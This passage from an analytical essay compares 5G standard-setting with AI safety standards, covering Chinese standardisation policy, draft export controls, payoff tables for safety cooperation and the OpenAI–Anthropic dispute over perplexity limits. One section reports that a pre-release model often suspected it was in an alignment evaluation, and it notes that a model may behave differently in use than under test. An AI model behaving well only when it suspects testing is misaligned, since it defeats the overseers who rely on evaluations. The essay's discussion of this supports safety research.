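Chinese documents also treat AI standards as a matter of national strength. For *Strategic technology competition revisited*, Zhu, Sinkkonen and Mattlin analysed 38 documents, starting with five Chinese policies on AI standardisation from a legal database and following their references to the rest. They write that Chinese policymakers believe first-tier companies set standards, second-tier ones develop technology and third-tier ones sell products.

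But nearly half of the 38 documents supported giving companies and the market a larger role in setting standards. The government would guide the work and focus on basic requirements, while companies would write the standards that make products competitive. Zhu and colleagues point out that this brings in conflicting interests. For example, companies that develop generative AI don't generally share the authorities' interest in social stability, which makes it hard to agree on standards for moderating content. Chinese companies may therefore not share a common position even when an official strategy calls for national leadership.

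The study relies on official documents, so it is better evidence of what the Chinese government wants than of what Chinese experts do in meetings. The researchers decided against interviews in China because the subject was too sensitive. They report that analysts at CAICT, a Chinese state research institute, described the American approach to standards as a "high-intensity government intervention model".

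Western resistance has also affected where China promotes its standards. Zhu and colleagues find that China increasingly promotes them to developing countries through its Belt and Road Initiative and the BRICS group of emerging economies, and encourages others to adopt its open-source AI. If developers build on a Chinese model, its technical conventions can spread without a vote in any committee. *Geopolitics of AI technical standards will heat up* (2024) argued that China was more interested in creating a market for its exports than in spreading its political norms. The facial-recognition proposals fit that view, since Chinese companies sold surveillance systems abroad, but these systems may also have political consequences in the countries that buy them.

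In Brussels, the recent dispute is more about openness than about China. In November 2026 the ombudswoman Teresa Anjinho asked the European Commission to make sure that the organisations writing standards for the AI Act work more transparently, according to the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026). JTC 21's standards can determine how a company proves that it obeys the law, so outsiders have a stronger claim to know who wrote them than who wrote an ordinary product standard. EU rules already leave formal decisions on these standards to national standards bodies, but those bodies can still send employees of American and Chinese companies to take part.

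### China's draft export controls

China's own export controls could limit what its experts can share. On 16 October 2026, China proposed adding 40 technologies to its list of prohibited and restricted exports. The Ministry of Commerce notice, *商务部 科技部公告2026年第48号 就修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》公开征求意见并对相关技术出口实施临时登记管理* (2026), says that 23 of them concern AI, including large models, agents and computing clusters. The public could comment until 15 November.

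The draft affects standards work, but with generous exceptions. A ministry spokesperson quoted in *商务部详解修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》* (Xie and Huang, 2026) said that AI technology exported as part of international standard-setting would qualify for automatic licences or similar arrangements, so companies could export almost as soon as they filed. Technology already public through open-source releases or academic papers would be exempt.

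This is less permissive than the American exemption of 2024, which takes qualifying standards work outside the export rules. A company may still have to file for an automatic licence, which is easy for a prepared proposal but awkward when another delegate asks an unexpected technical question. Companies may also be unsure how much detail counts as exporting a technology, as American companies were after the Huawei listing.

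Cybersecurity could cause more trouble. The draft would prohibit exports of AI technology for generating and altering malicious code, and restrict exports of AI technology for finding software vulnerabilities. Experts writing a standard for testing whether a model can carry out cyberattacks might need to discuss both kinds of technology. They could use published methods freely, but the most useful tests may be ones that developers keep secret. An automatic licence probably wouldn't cover a prohibited technology.

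Until the new list takes effect, exporters must register transfers of the listed technologies in advance. The notice mentions sales of intellectual property, licences for use abroad and foreign takeovers of the technology's owner, and the ministry can add other cases. The notice doesn't mention standards meetings. No public evidence so far shows that the controls have kept a Chinese expert from attending one or answering a question.

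### Ordinary cooperation

American and Chinese experts continue to write AI standards together. SC 42's American secretariat has administered projects led by Chinese experts, including ISO/IEC 5259-4, a 2024 standard on managing the quality of data used in machine learning. Fu and Economic Daily both report a claim by Fan Kefeng of the China Electronics Standardization Institute that EU bodies have adopted the standard as an important technical reference for assessing compliance with AI rules. Fan's institute has an interest in promoting the standard, and neither report names the EU bodies. A technical reference also need not have the legal effect of a standard cited in the Official Journal. Still, the standard needed support from many countries to pass.

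Companies from the two countries have also worked together on the security of generative AI. In April 2024 the World Digital Technology Academy, a group based in Geneva, published two standards for testing it. Experts from OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia were involved, as were experts from Ant Group, Baidu and Tencent. The group has much less authority than ISO or the ITU, and nobody has to follow its standards, which probably made cooperation easier.

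At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, the Chinese developer Zhipu AI joined OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and others in promising to publish a safety framework for their most capable models and set thresholds for intolerable risks. The promise was voluntary and let each company define its own thresholds, so Zhipu and its American competitors agreed to follow a similar process but not to observe the same limits.

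China Money Network's *China Proposes New Export Controls on AI Technology* (2026) reports that Washington and Beijing agreed to begin discussions on AI after President Xi Jinping's visit to the United States. It is unclear from the report whether these discussions will cover standards.

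## Which lessons of 5G apply to AI safety standards?

The 5G case is a good guide to how rivals bargain over a standard, but a poor guide to whether companies will follow a safety standard once it exists. A phone that departs from the radio standard doesn't connect. An AI model that departs from a safety standard may work perfectly well and reach customers sooner. The two cases also differ in other ways that affect rivalry:

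| Feature | 5G channel codes | Standards for the most capable AI models |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Let equipment from different makers work together | Prevent harm, including to people who never use the product |
| Reward for getting one's way | Royalties and a head start | Few royalties, but lower costs if the standard matches what a company already does |
| Evidence of merit | Simulated error rates, estimates of hardware cost | Tests of dangerous abilities, expert judgement |
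| Who is in the room | Several hundred member companies with one vote each | National committees, government agencies and developers, mostly in separate rooms |
| Legal force | Voluntary, but equipment can't connect without it | Mostly voluntary, though some laws rely on standards or company frameworks |
| Speed | One release every 15 to 24 months | Formal standards take years, while models change within months |
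| Cost of a wrong choice | Somewhat worse or more expensive phones for a decade | Anything from wasted effort to irreversible harm |

Royalties matter less than in 5G because a safety standard contains little that anyone could patent. A rule requiring developers to test whether a model can help build a biological weapon, for example, earns no royalties for whoever proposed it. But a company still gains if the standard matches its existing procedures and competitors have to change theirs. A large developer may even welcome paperwork requirements if smaller competitors can't afford to comply.

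AI models can improve greatly within a single 3GPP release cycle. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, a report for the evaluator METR, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) measured the length of tasks, mostly in software, that a model can complete half the time. They found that this length was doubling about every 3.6 months. At that pace, it would grow about 18-fold in 15 months, 3GPP's shortest release cycle. A committee that fixed its tests at the start of the cycle would finish with tests designed for much weaker models.

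A mistake in 2016 would have been much less serious than a mistake in an AI safety standard could be. Keeping 4G's code for the control channel would have done little harm, and 3GPP could have replaced it in 6G. A safety standard that overlooks a dangerous ability could contribute to a disaster, and one that is too strict could delay useful products, such as tools for finding new medicines.

### Choosing a code

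Small payoff tables show why companies follow a radio standard without supervision. The numbers here are illustrations of what each side prefers, not estimates of profits. In each cell, the first number is what camp 1 gets and the second is what camp 2 gets:

| | Camp 2 uses LDPC | Camp 2 uses polar |
|---|---|---|
| **Camp 1 uses LDPC** | 3, 2 | 0, 0 |
| **Camp 1 uses polar** | 0, 0 | 2, 3 |

Both camps want a common code, because incompatible equipment is worth nothing to either, but they disagree about which one. If they settle on LDPC, Camp 2 gets a payoff of 2 instead of the 3 it would have got with polar codes. Switching to polar codes on its own would give it 0, so it stays with LDPC. The camps argue over who gains more before the decision, but afterwards even the loser has a reason to comply.

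Having two channels to decide on makes a compromise easier. If the channels were equally valuable, choosing LDPC for both would give camp 1 a total of 6 and camp 2 a total of 4, while letting each camp have its preferred code on one channel would give both 5. The split that RAN1 reached in Reno looks similar, except that the data channel was worth more.

### Keeping a safety promise

Now suppose that two AI developers, or two countries, each decide whether to adopt costly safeguards. A strict developer tests its models for longer and delays release if it finds a problem, while a lax one skips this work:

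| | B is strict | B is lax |
|---|---|---|
| **A is strict** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **A is lax** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

Suppose A and B each choose to be strict or lax about safety. A does better by being lax whatever B does, getting a payoff of 4 instead of 3 if B is strict, and 1 instead of 0 if B is lax. The same is true for B, so both are lax and get 1 each, although they would get 3 each if both were strict. Signing a standard doesn't change this, because each still gains by breaking it.

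The outlook improves a lot if being lax against a strict rival is worth only 2:

| | B is strict | B is lax |
|---|---|---|
| **A is strict** | 3, 3 | 0, 2 |
| **A is lax** | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

A now prefers to be strict if B is strict, but still prefers to be lax if B is lax. If A thinks that B will be strict with probability *p*, strictness is worth 3*p* on average and laxness is worth 2*p* + (1 − *p*) = 1 + *p*, so strictness is better only if *p* is above one half. Two developers that both want safeguards can therefore end up without them because neither trusts the other to adopt them.

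In *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019) list conditions that make developers more likely to cooperate on safety, including that they trust each other, gain little by cheating a cooperative rival, and lose little if the rival cheats. The gap between 4 and 2 in the tables depends partly on how much a few months' lead is worth, whether customers avoid unsafe products, and whether the developer has to pay for the damage it causes.

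Companies disagree with outsiders, and sometimes with each other, about which table is closer to reality. OpenAI argues that cautious developers need shared rules to avoid falling behind, and says its pause in training in September 2026 came "at a real competitive cost" (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*). According to *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026), Anthropic delayed the pretraining of its next model by six weeks in November. Both companies slowed down without a binding agreement, which they should never do if the bleaker table is right. But a delay of weeks is a small sacrifice, and it doesn't show that either company would accept a year's delay while the other carried on.

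### Why a safety standard needs inspectors

A phone with the wrong channel code fails immediately, but people outside an AI company cannot easily see that the company has skipped a safety test. Customers might even prefer the less safe model because it refuses fewer requests, and an accident may happen much later or hurt someone else.

Inspection can change the incentives. Suppose that inspectors catch a lax developer 60% of the time and that the penalty is 2, so the expected penalty is 1.2. In the bleaker table, being lax against a strict rival then yields 2.8 instead of 4, which is less than the 3 from being strict. Being lax against a lax rival yields −0.2 instead of 1, which is less than the 0 from being strict. Strictness is now the better choice in both cases, but only as long as detection is likely and the penalty is real. With a 40% chance of detection, the expected penalty falls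 to 0.8 and being lax is again the better choice.

Organizations outside a standards body can do the inspections. Cihon (2019), in *Standards for AI Governance*, argued that existing standards bodies can build expert agreement and that other institutions can then enforce the resulting standards, formally or informally. For instance, a regulator can write a standard into law, or a large customer can refuse to buy from a company without a certificate. Cihon noted that companies around the world had accepted significant costs to follow environmental standards. Certification bodies checked compliance with those standards and customers asked for it, but there is much less certification and customer demand for the most capable AI models.

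### Power and technical merit

Political scientists have long disputed how far power determines technical standards. Krasner studied international rules for telecommunications and radio spectrum, among other cases, in *Global Communications and National Power* (1991). He argued that many different agreements can leave every country better off than no agreement, so the conflict is over which one to choose. Countries can use power to determine who takes part, set the rules of the negotiation (including who moves first) or change what the others gain and lose.

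The table for the two codes shows this situation, which fits the 2016 dispute well if companies replace countries. The 71% rule gave both camps bargaining power regardless of whose code was better, although technical merit did narrow the choice of codes.

Krasner's account fits safety standards less well. In coordination problems, power matters most while the parties are choosing. But when each party gains by breaking the agreement, someone has to keep using power to enforce it. The EU can do this in its own market by excluding products that break its rules. Washington and Beijing can't do this in each other's markets, where most of the leading developers are based.

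*Setting International Standards* (Mattli and Büthe, 2003) argues that success depends on how well a country's own standards system fits the international one. It rejects the explanations that engineers merely find the best solution and that powerful states dictate the result. In Europe, national bodies feed into ISO and IEC in an orderly way, so companies learn about new projects early and can present one position. The American system has many competing standards bodies, which makes this harder. Companies that arrive late have to pay to switch to standards that others have already written.

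Companies have their own votes at 3GPP, so a company's preparation matters more there than how well its country's standards system fits the international one. That fit should matter more for AI standards at SC 42, where national committees vote. China's coordinated system may suit SC 42 better than America's does.

American developers wrote the first detailed safety frameworks for the most capable models, so a future international standard would probably borrow their concepts, and everyone else would have to adapt. Zhu and colleagues argue nearly the opposite about emerging technologies in general. They say latecomers have a better chance of writing global rules where none exist yet. They also find that weaknesses in basic AI research limit Chinese firms' ability to set standards through the market. China therefore has more opportunity to shape standards in committees than through industry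 practice.

### What each committee can measure

RAN1 could settle much of its argument by simulation. Companies agreed on message lengths, code rates and models of a noisy channel, then counted how many blocks each decoder got wrong, so a rival could check a claim by running the same simulation. Hardware costs were harder to compare, but all the companies accepted that fewer errors at the same signal strength were better.

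Safety tests have no such simple score. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group for leading developers, describes a test in which novices simulate the main steps of a biological attack, some with access to the model and some without. The testers compare how often each group succeeds. The result depends on how skilled the novices are, how long they have and which steps the simulation leaves out. Even if everyone accepted the result, they could still disagree about how large an increase in success is intolerable.

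A test that finds no problem also proves less about an AI model than about a 5G decoder. A decoder that handles a million simulated blocks correctly will very likely handle similar blocks on a real network. If a model fails to help a novice during a test, it may lack the ability, or the testers may have prompted it badly. A model can also recognize that it is being tested. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (UK AI Security Institute, 2026) reports that a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. A model that behaves well because it suspects a test may behave differently in use.

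Easy tests become useless as models improve. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, explains that developers justify releasing a model partly by putting an upper limit on its risk. A test can supply that limit only if the model fails it, because a pass shows that the model is at least that capable but not how much more it can do. The essay suggests measuring models on problems that nobody has solved. That would restore the upper limit for some abilities, but testers would learn little from open mathematical problems about whether a model would help a criminal.

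### The perplexity dispute

In November and December 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic publicly disagreed about how to measure the abilities that a safety standard might limit. Developers first train a language model to predict text, a stage called pretraining. Perplexity measures how uncertain the model's predictions are. A model that always gave the correct next piece of text a probability of one in eight would have a perplexity of 8, and a perfect predictor would have a perplexity of 1. Pretraining loss is the logarithm of perplexity, so lower is better for both.

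In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), published the company's own measurements and proposed using perplexity to compare developers. Pachocki wanted developers to agree on "common limits", based on perplexity and other measurements, and to cross each one only after reaching a specific milestone in their ability to understand and monitor AI. Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief executive and president, backed the idea a week later in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, calling for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. As Constantin notes, they did not say where the first limit should be, who would check it or what would happen to a developer that broke it.

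Limiting pre-training perplexity has advantages that its critics sometimes underrate. Perplexity is a single number that improves gradually, and using it doesn't require anyone to guess which dangerous ability will appear next. Pachocki expects "further transformative capabilities" soon but admits to not knowing what they will be, and a test can only look for abilities that its designers thought of. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) says that a perplexity limit is also harder to bend than a promise to write a convincing safety case.

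Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, replied for Anthropic, where he is chief science officer. He called loss an "excellent research tool" but a flawed basis for a limit. His main objection is that it ignores the second stage of training, reinforcement learning, in which developers reward a model for such things as solving problems and writing working code. Faisal reports Kaplan's figures for four OpenAI models:

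| Model | Pretraining loss (lower is better) | Capability score (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.90 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.90 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

A limit set at a loss of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but not the more capable o3. The scores come from Anthropic's internal version of a public index, so outsiders can't fully check them, but OpenAI's chart shows the same weakness. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, observes that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart, differ little in pretraining. A limit on loss would therefore have missed most of OpenAI's progress in that period.

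Kaplan also thinks that a limit would be easy to evade and would push companies towards reinforcement learning. According to 凤凰网's *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应* (2026), a Chinese news report on the reply, he thinks reinforcement learning carries a greater risk that models will depart from what people intend. Anthropic has thousands of environments for this training and has evidence that flawed ones contributed to some recent incidents. The objection is serious because a limit that shifted work towards a less safe method could do harm even if everyone obeyed it.

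Larsen and colleagues give a deliberately silly example of evasion, in which a company trains a very capable model that never uses the letter Z. The model would assign zero probability to every Z, so its perplexity on ordinary text would be infinite and it would comply with any limit on how low perplexity may go. Auditors would notice this trick, but they might disagree about whether a less obvious change to the training data was cheating.

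Even an honest comparison can favour one company. Models read text in tokens, which may be words or parts of words. Suppose two models both give the correct next word a probability of 1/16. One treats the word as a single token and has a perplexity of 16. The other splits it into two tokens and gives each a probability of 1/4 (1/4 × 1/4 = 1/16), so its perplexity per token is only 4. Davidmanheim (2026) pointed out in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but...* that Anthropic uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI, so a simple limit per token would make Anthropic's models look closer to the limit than they are. OpenAI employees replied that this was not a specific proposal and that adjusting for the difference would be easy.

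Larsen and colleagues are right that perplexity is easy to adjust for different tokenizers, for instance by dividing by the number of characters instead of tokens. They also think a third party could easily prepare a common set of texts for all developers. Companies in RAN1 had similar arguments about how to compare codes fairly, and mostly resolved them. These measurement problems don't justify giving up on a standard. Deciding what to allow at a given perplexity is much harder, because perplexity doesn't show whether anyone can control the model.

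The companies' positions are closer than the headlines suggest. Pachocki acknowledged that loss doesn't capture progress outside pretraining, and proposed using other measurements too. Kaplan wants to also measure what finished models can do, how well they can evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. Lorica (2026) likewise argues in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that AI's share of research work and progress in monitoring deserve at least as much attention as the usual performance measures.

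Both companies are American, so rivalry between countries can't explain the dispute. Their commercial interests might have influenced them, but their positions also follow from weaknesses in the available measures. If a Chinese company had proposed a measure that made an American competitor look closer to the limit, critics could easily have called the same disagreement manipulation.

### Checking work that companies keep secret

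3GPP publishes contributions, so competitors can rerun the simulations in them. AI developers have good reasons not to publish equally detailed evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how far AI was speeding up the company's research. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, because it might have helped other developers. METR could still publish its main conclusions and say what kinds of evidence were missing. Readers therefore have to trust METR's judgement more than RAN1's members ever had to trust each other's.

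Proposals to limit research run into the same problem. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Dean and Larsen (2026) suggest that companies record all the computing they do and publish the share that goes into making models more capable. In their example, a slowdown cuts that share from 66% to 20%, which leaves more for customers and other uses. They don't think the basic records would be reliable enough, because companies under pressure would look for loopholes. They estimate that further auditing could reduce the error to about 6% even if companies did this, but nobody has tried such a system on this scale.

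Companies could also relabel their work. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, want a definition that still works if companies change or rename what they do. The simplest definition would count everything an AI company does as a capabilities activity, but this would discourage safety research too. They therefore allow exceptions, but would rather count some harmless work by mistake than miss work that speeds up AI. A radio standard rarely has this problem, because it specifies the signal and lets each company decide how to produce it.

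The United States and China would likely disagree over who should do the inspecting. Kaplan suggests placing outside auditors inside AI companies. An American company is unlikely to give such access to anyone Beijing trusts, and a Chinese company is just as unlikely to give it to anyone Washington trusts. Each country could inspect its own developers instead, but the other would need a reason to believe the results.

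### Could rivalry do more damage than it did in 5G?

People who expect rivalry to distort AI standards more than radio standards can cite these measurement problems. In 2016, the evidence favouring LDPC on long blocks limited what Huawei could win. A government that wants a safety standard to suit its own industry or censorship rules faces no equally clear test. It can always ask for more evidence, and the delay may serve it as well as a favourable text would. *Global Rivalry over Leadership in ICT Standardization* also notes that AI standards raise complex ethical questions, which engineers can't answer for everyone.

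*Competition and cooperation in artificial intelligence standard setting* (von Ingersleben-Seip, 2023) offers some support for this view. It finds that governments are much less willing to cooperate on ethical standards for AI in international organisations than technical experts are on technical ones. It attributes the difference to who takes part, what they are discussing and what kind of game they are playing. Safety standards for the most capable models don't fit neatly into either group. Test methods are technical, but deciding how much risk to accept isn't, and governments will probably insist on making that decision.

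The same article also offers good evidence for the more hopeful view, because it finds that experts from the United States and China readily work together on technical standards. Experts on AI safety standards may have less to fight over than radio engineers did, since safety tests don't earn royalties. Some dangers also threaten every country. If a model helps someone create a dangerous pathogen, people in the developer's own country may suffer as much as anyone else. Cihon argued that international standards could build trust among countries and developers as well as spread good practice.

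I find no reason in the payoff tables to rely on shared danger alone.

In the bleaker scenario, both developers know they would be better off if both were strict, but both are lax anyway. Low royalties also have a drawback, because they give companies less reason to send good engineers to long meetings. Cihon warned that the early work at ISO and the IEEE focused on market efficiency and ethical concerns, and might neglect safety in fundamental research.

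Rivalry can help with that. *Global Rivalry over Leadership in ICT Standardization* distinguishes vigorous competition within a neutral process, which standards bodies expect, from competition to bias the process. The first kind served 5G well when opponents of polar codes searched the literature for weaknesses and Huawei answered with a working chip. Similarly, twelve days after OpenAI released perplexity figures, which developers usually keep secret, Kaplan published Anthropic's and wrote that he was "responding in kind". Governments that see AI standards as a contest may also pay for tests and experts that the market wouldn't fund.

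But rivals mainly look for faults that hurt them. If a safety test is too easy for every developer, none of them has a commercial reason to complain. Someone without a model to sell has to look for that kind of fault, and public money would do more good funding that work than paying for each proposal.

A more basic objection is that 5G is the wrong precedent. Mobile networks needed one standard, so the main danger was a split. AI safety doesn't need identical rules everywhere, and two different strict standards would protect people better than a single lax one. Limits on radio interference are a closer comparison. A phone that transmits too strongly outside its assigned frequencies may work well for its owner while disturbing other people's equipment, so regulators require tests for this before the phone can be sold, whereas the channel code needs no such regulation.

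This objection is largely right about compliance, but it goes too far if it means that common standards don't matter. If the United States and China use different tests, neither can easily tell whether the other is being strict. In the second safety table, each needs to think that the other is more likely than not to be strict. Shared measurement methods may therefore be more useful than shared rules, and experts can work on these methods before their governments agree on limits.

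### Which lessons carry over

The content of the final standard is a better measure of influence than the number of documents submitted, for AI as for 5G. Early drafts will probably matter more for AI than they did for 5G in 2016, because a committee has less reason to abandon a draft when nobody can show by simulation that another approach is better.

3GPP's 71% threshold makes it difficult for one country to impose a bad standard, but a similar threshold could be a weakness for AI safety because it makes a strict standard just as difficult to adopt. If a minority blocked the choice of a channel code, no company could sell compatible 5G equipment, so the minority also lost by holding out. If a minority blocks a safety standard, developers can carry on as before, which may be what the minority wants. Without a commercial deadline, the pressure to agree may have to come from a law or the threat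 of one.

Voluntary adoption also works differently for AI safety. Sheehan and Feldgoise consider it the most important defence against manipulation, since companies can ignore a bad standard. They add that a divided committee can publish several options and let the market choose, as ISO did with shipping containers. Container buyers could see which size suited them, but AI buyers can't see most of the risk, and much of it falls on other people, so the market might well choose the cheapest safeguards. Companies could also ignore a good safety standard altogether.

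Dividing a subject so that each camp gets something may still help rivals agree, but the details matter more than they did in Reno. Suppose OpenAI and Anthropic compromised by setting limits of 0.89 on pretraining loss and 145 on the capability score. GPT-4.5 would cross only the first limit and o3 only the second. If a developer had to stop when a model crossed either limit, the compromise would stop both models. If a developer had to stop only when a model crossed both, the compromise would stop neither, even though each company could say that the standard included its preferred measure.

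Including rivals in standards work still makes sense, but it is harder for AI than it was for 5G, because the 5G standard itself revealed little that was sensitive. A good test of whether a model can help with cyberattacks or biological weapons may contain dangerous information, and a developer's most convincing evidence may be useful to its competitors. Experts from rival countries could write the general method together and leave the sensitive questions to a few trusted testers. Each side would then have to accept results it can't reproduce, which RAN1's members seldom had to do.
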